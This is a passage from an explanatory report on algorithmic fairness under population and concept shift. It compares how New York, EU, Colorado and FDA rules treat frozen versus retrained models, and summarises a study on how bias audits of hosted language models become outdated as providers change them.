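The methods that work without labels fail under concept shift. When rents rose for group B, the lender's approval rate stayed at 44%, so the threshold repair would still estimate a prevalence of 40%, although the true figure had fallen to 32%. Causal feature selection doesn't help either, because Singh and colleagues exclude changes in the direct causes of the outcome. Only three of the 20 works in Zhao and colleagues' list address concept shift, and all three need data from the new population.

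If the shift lowers everyone's chances in a similar way, recalibrating each group's scores with new labels may be enough, without a refit. Recalibration can't help if people within a group should now be ranked differently. Suppose a tenant and a homeowner in group B both have a score of 0.8, and the rise in rents lowers the tenant's chance of repaying to 0.6. If equal numbers of tenants and homeowners in the group have that score, recalibration gives them all 0.7. No threshold can then approve the homeowner and refuse the tenant. A model refitted on recent loans can learn to tell them apart, provided the records show who rents.

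The lender also needs new labels for applicants unlike anyone in its records, such as people who earn their living through an app that didn't exist when the lender trained its model. Weighting old records can't represent these applicants because none of the records describe people like them. Worst-case training would put their chance of repaying near 50%, so a lender with a threshold of 70% would refuse them and never collect the labels it needs. To get those labels, it has to lend to some of them and wait to see who repays.

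## How do audits and laws treat models that change, or stay fixed while the world changes?

Laws on automated decisions rarely require a developer to freeze or retrain a model, but the tests and approvals they do require influence that choice. Under the rules in the table, a change in the population does not by itself trigger a new fairness test.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Frozen model, changed population | Retrained model |
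|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | In force | Yearly audit | Same yearly audit, no extra one |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Monitoring, with no set date for a new test | New assessment after a substantial change, unless planned in advance |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Repealed before it took effect | Yearly assessment | Extra assessment within 90 days of a substantial change |
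| Colorado's 2026 law | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No assessment | No assessment |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical devices | In force; advance plans are optional | No set date for a new test | New application for significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them |

### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Under the final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, DCWP (2023), an employer may use such software only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

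The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 56% of group A and 32% of group B, the ratio for group B is 0.57. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The audit also doesn't compare selections with later performance, so it wouldn't detect a concept shift like the rise in rents, which left the lender's approval rates unchanged.

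The law requires a new audit every year, even if the tool and the applicants haven't changed, but it doesn't require an extra one when a tool is retrained. If an employer commissions an audit in January and retrains the tool in February, the audit stays valid until the following January, although it describes a model the employer no longer uses. The law therefore gives employers little reason to prefer either freezing or retraining.

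### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as a credit model, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

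Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Providers of credit and hiring systems do this without an outside examiner. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and described in the technical documentation don't count.

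A lender could, for example, document that it will refit its model every January on the last three years of loans, recalculate the weights, and use the new model only if the equal opportunity gap is below 5 points. Refits that follow this plan would probably not need a new assessment. Switching to a different algorithm because an unexpected gap has opened might need one, so the rule favours planned retraining over unplanned repairs.

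Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A lender that retrains only on the people it approved has this problem. The duty adds work to continual retraining that a frozen model avoids, because a frozen model doesn't learn from its own decisions. It is less clear whether the article covers a lender that refits its model by hand once a year. Such a model doesn't learn between refits, but each refit still lacks outcomes for the applicants the lender rejected.

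Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, even if the model is frozen, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. But the article doesn't specify when providers must test fairness again or how much change would require a new test, and the Act sets no maximum for any fairness gap. The amended text in ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Chapter IX* gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

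The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to measure gaps between groups. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and they follow the same safeguards. A bank that buys its credit model from another company could then test how the model treats different ethnic groups among its own customers.

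The strongest incentive to freeze a model comes from Article 111(2), a transition rule that exempts systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender that introduces a model in November 2027 could run it unchanged for years without the monitoring that Article 72 requires. A competitor that starts in January 2028 would have to monitor its model from the start. If the first lender redesigned its model to close a new gap, it could lose the exemption.

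### Colorado's repealed assessments

Colorado's 2024 act, as Liu summarises it, would have required a company to assess a system's impact when it began using the system, every year afterwards, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The act made an exception for changes from continued learning that the company had planned in its first assessment. A frozen model would still have needed a yearly review.

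The act never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The new law drops the impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies will instead have to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review. These rights may help someone whose file contains an error, but an applicant can't tell from a single refusal that a gap has opened between groups. The law doesn't reward companies for updating a model or require them to check whether an old one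 is still fair.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States usually have to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining can be such a change, which is a good reason to keep a model fixed.

A manufacturer can avoid repeated applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

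1. A list of specific planned changes, such as retraining on new data to improve accuracy.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates. It names what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift, and explains how newer data will supplement or replace older data.
3. An assessment of benefits and risks, including unintended bias.

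The FDA's current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts. Under the 2024 text, the test data should represent the patients who will use the device, for example in race, sex and age. The manufacturer sets the criteria for success in advance and doesn't release an update that fails them.

The manufacturer also compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose a plan lets accuracy fall by up to 2 points in any age group, and each update lowers accuracy for older patients by 1.5 points. Each update would pass the comparison with the previous version, but the second would fail the comparison with the original because the total loss would be 3 points.

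The plans are optional, and the guidance sets no date for testing an unchanged device on a changed population. A plan makes retraining much easier for a manufacturer, but only for changes the manufacturer foresaw. Significant changes outside the plan will probably still need a new application. A manufacturer that discovers an unexpected gap may therefore wait longer than one that makes a routine update.

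### Should audits follow the calendar or the data?

Liu argues that fairness audits should be timed to changes in the market, because a gap can open or close while the model stays the same, as seems to have happened in Cook County's southern suburbs. A single audit can therefore lead people to credit or blame an algorithm for a change the market caused.

Two court settlements also require checks when the model changes or at set intervals, rather than when the data change. Under a 2024 settlement, the tenant-screening company SafeRent must have a third party validate any new score before using it. Meta agreed in 2022 to report to an independent reviewer every four months, which is more often than New York requires audits.

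Liu's argument is strongest for home values, because sale prices are public, arrive continuously and measure what the model predicts. A lender has no equally good signal, since loan outcomes can arrive a year late. Deho and colleagues found that drift in features is a poor guide to fairness. An audit trigger based on drift in applicants' features could set off audits that find nothing, and could miss a rise in rents that doesn't show up in applications.

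Fixed dates are also easier to enforce. An inspector only has to check the date of the last audit, whereas a rule based on drift would require calculations from records that the company controls. New York has struggled to enforce even a fixed-date rule. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller's office reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one.

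The disadvantage of auditing on fixed dates is delay. If a fairness gap can open at any time of year, a yearly audit finds it six months later on average. Quarterly audits would cut the average delay to six weeks but cost four times as much.

A rule could keep the yearly audit and require an earlier one when a public index, such as regional rents or home prices, moves by a set amount. Companies couldn't manipulate the index, and inspectors could look it up. Between 2017 and 2022, home prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods in Cook County's southern suburbs and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Requiring an audit each time this gap in growth widened by 20 percentage points would have added about three audits in those five years. This would cost less than quarterly audits, but it works only where a public index tracks the outcome that matters.

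### Why a user who changes nothing may not have a static model

Rules that apply when a model changes depend on someone knowing when it changes. A company that uses a language model over the internet may not know, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the provider can change the system without changing the model's name.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long a bias audit of such models stays accurate. Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic read a startup pitch and a short founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university and in their gender and origin, as signalled by names and pronouns. Three of the six universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua).

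Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, then tested six models on six different pitches in October 2026. Each model judged 216 founder profiles 25 times each, making 5,400 calls per pitch. The three audits covered 13 months and 248,400 calls.

Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name in September 2026. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts as a year earlier. The table shows some of the differences in investment, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts:

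| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite minus other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female minus male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French minus white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese minus American university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British minus American university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage for elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and the advantage for French names disappeared. The overall pattern differed between the two years (P = 0.005) in a test that treated the 36 founder names, not the thousands of calls, as the independent observations. No single difference passed that stricter test after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for any particular one. Facchini did not record which model answered in 2025, so the cause remains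 unknown.

Newer models had the same preference in a different size or form. The next table gives the extra amount that founders from elite universities received on average, counting a refusal as zero:

| Provider | Original model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

The overall pattern of effects differed between the original model and its successor in all four pairs. Of the changes in the elite advantage alone, only DeepSeek's remained significant after correction across all the pairs. Only the OpenAI models were run on the same day, so the passage of a year may have contributed to the differences in the other pairs.

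The preference also took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. The gap in how often it funded the two kinds of founder rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts it gave to funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

The elite advantage was positive in all 16 tests on the original pitch. Across the six pitches, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that an audit is evidence only about one model on one date. Facchini developed this theory after seeing the data from the first two audits. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair, since a degree is not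 a protected attribute and might be a valid reason to invest.

The elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the five weeks between the September and October 2026 runs, a larger change than GPT-4.1's over a year. An audit may become outdated within weeks, or a single run may measure the bias less precisely than one would expect from its thousands of calls. The study's one repetition per model isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

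Facchini also examined 43 passages in providers' documents and found two ways in which a model can change while its user does nothing. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but changes its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. According to its documents, OpenAI changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output. In "product drift", the provider replaces or withdraws the model. Since 8 October 2026, for example, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

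Providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice, although they had promised six in their policies. A New York employer can therefore hold a valid yearly audit of a hosted model that the provider has since replaced. In the EU, a company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model must monitor the system throughout its lifetime, but the Act, as Facchini reads it, sets no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

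Such a change can also undo a bias correction. Suppose a lender uses scores from a hosted model and sets different thresholds for two groups to equalise their true positive rates. If a new safety filter lowers the scores of one group, the thresholds no longer equalise the rates, even though the lender has changed nothing. A lender that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can prevent this by keeping the model, software and settings fixed.

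Facchini recommends that providers state in every response which model version answered, and that users repeat their audit whenever a provider announces a change. Version records would have revealed an unannounced replacement, but not the change in Claude, because its responses gave the same model name in both months. A user can catch that kind of change only by sending the hosted model the same test cases at regular intervals and comparing the answers.
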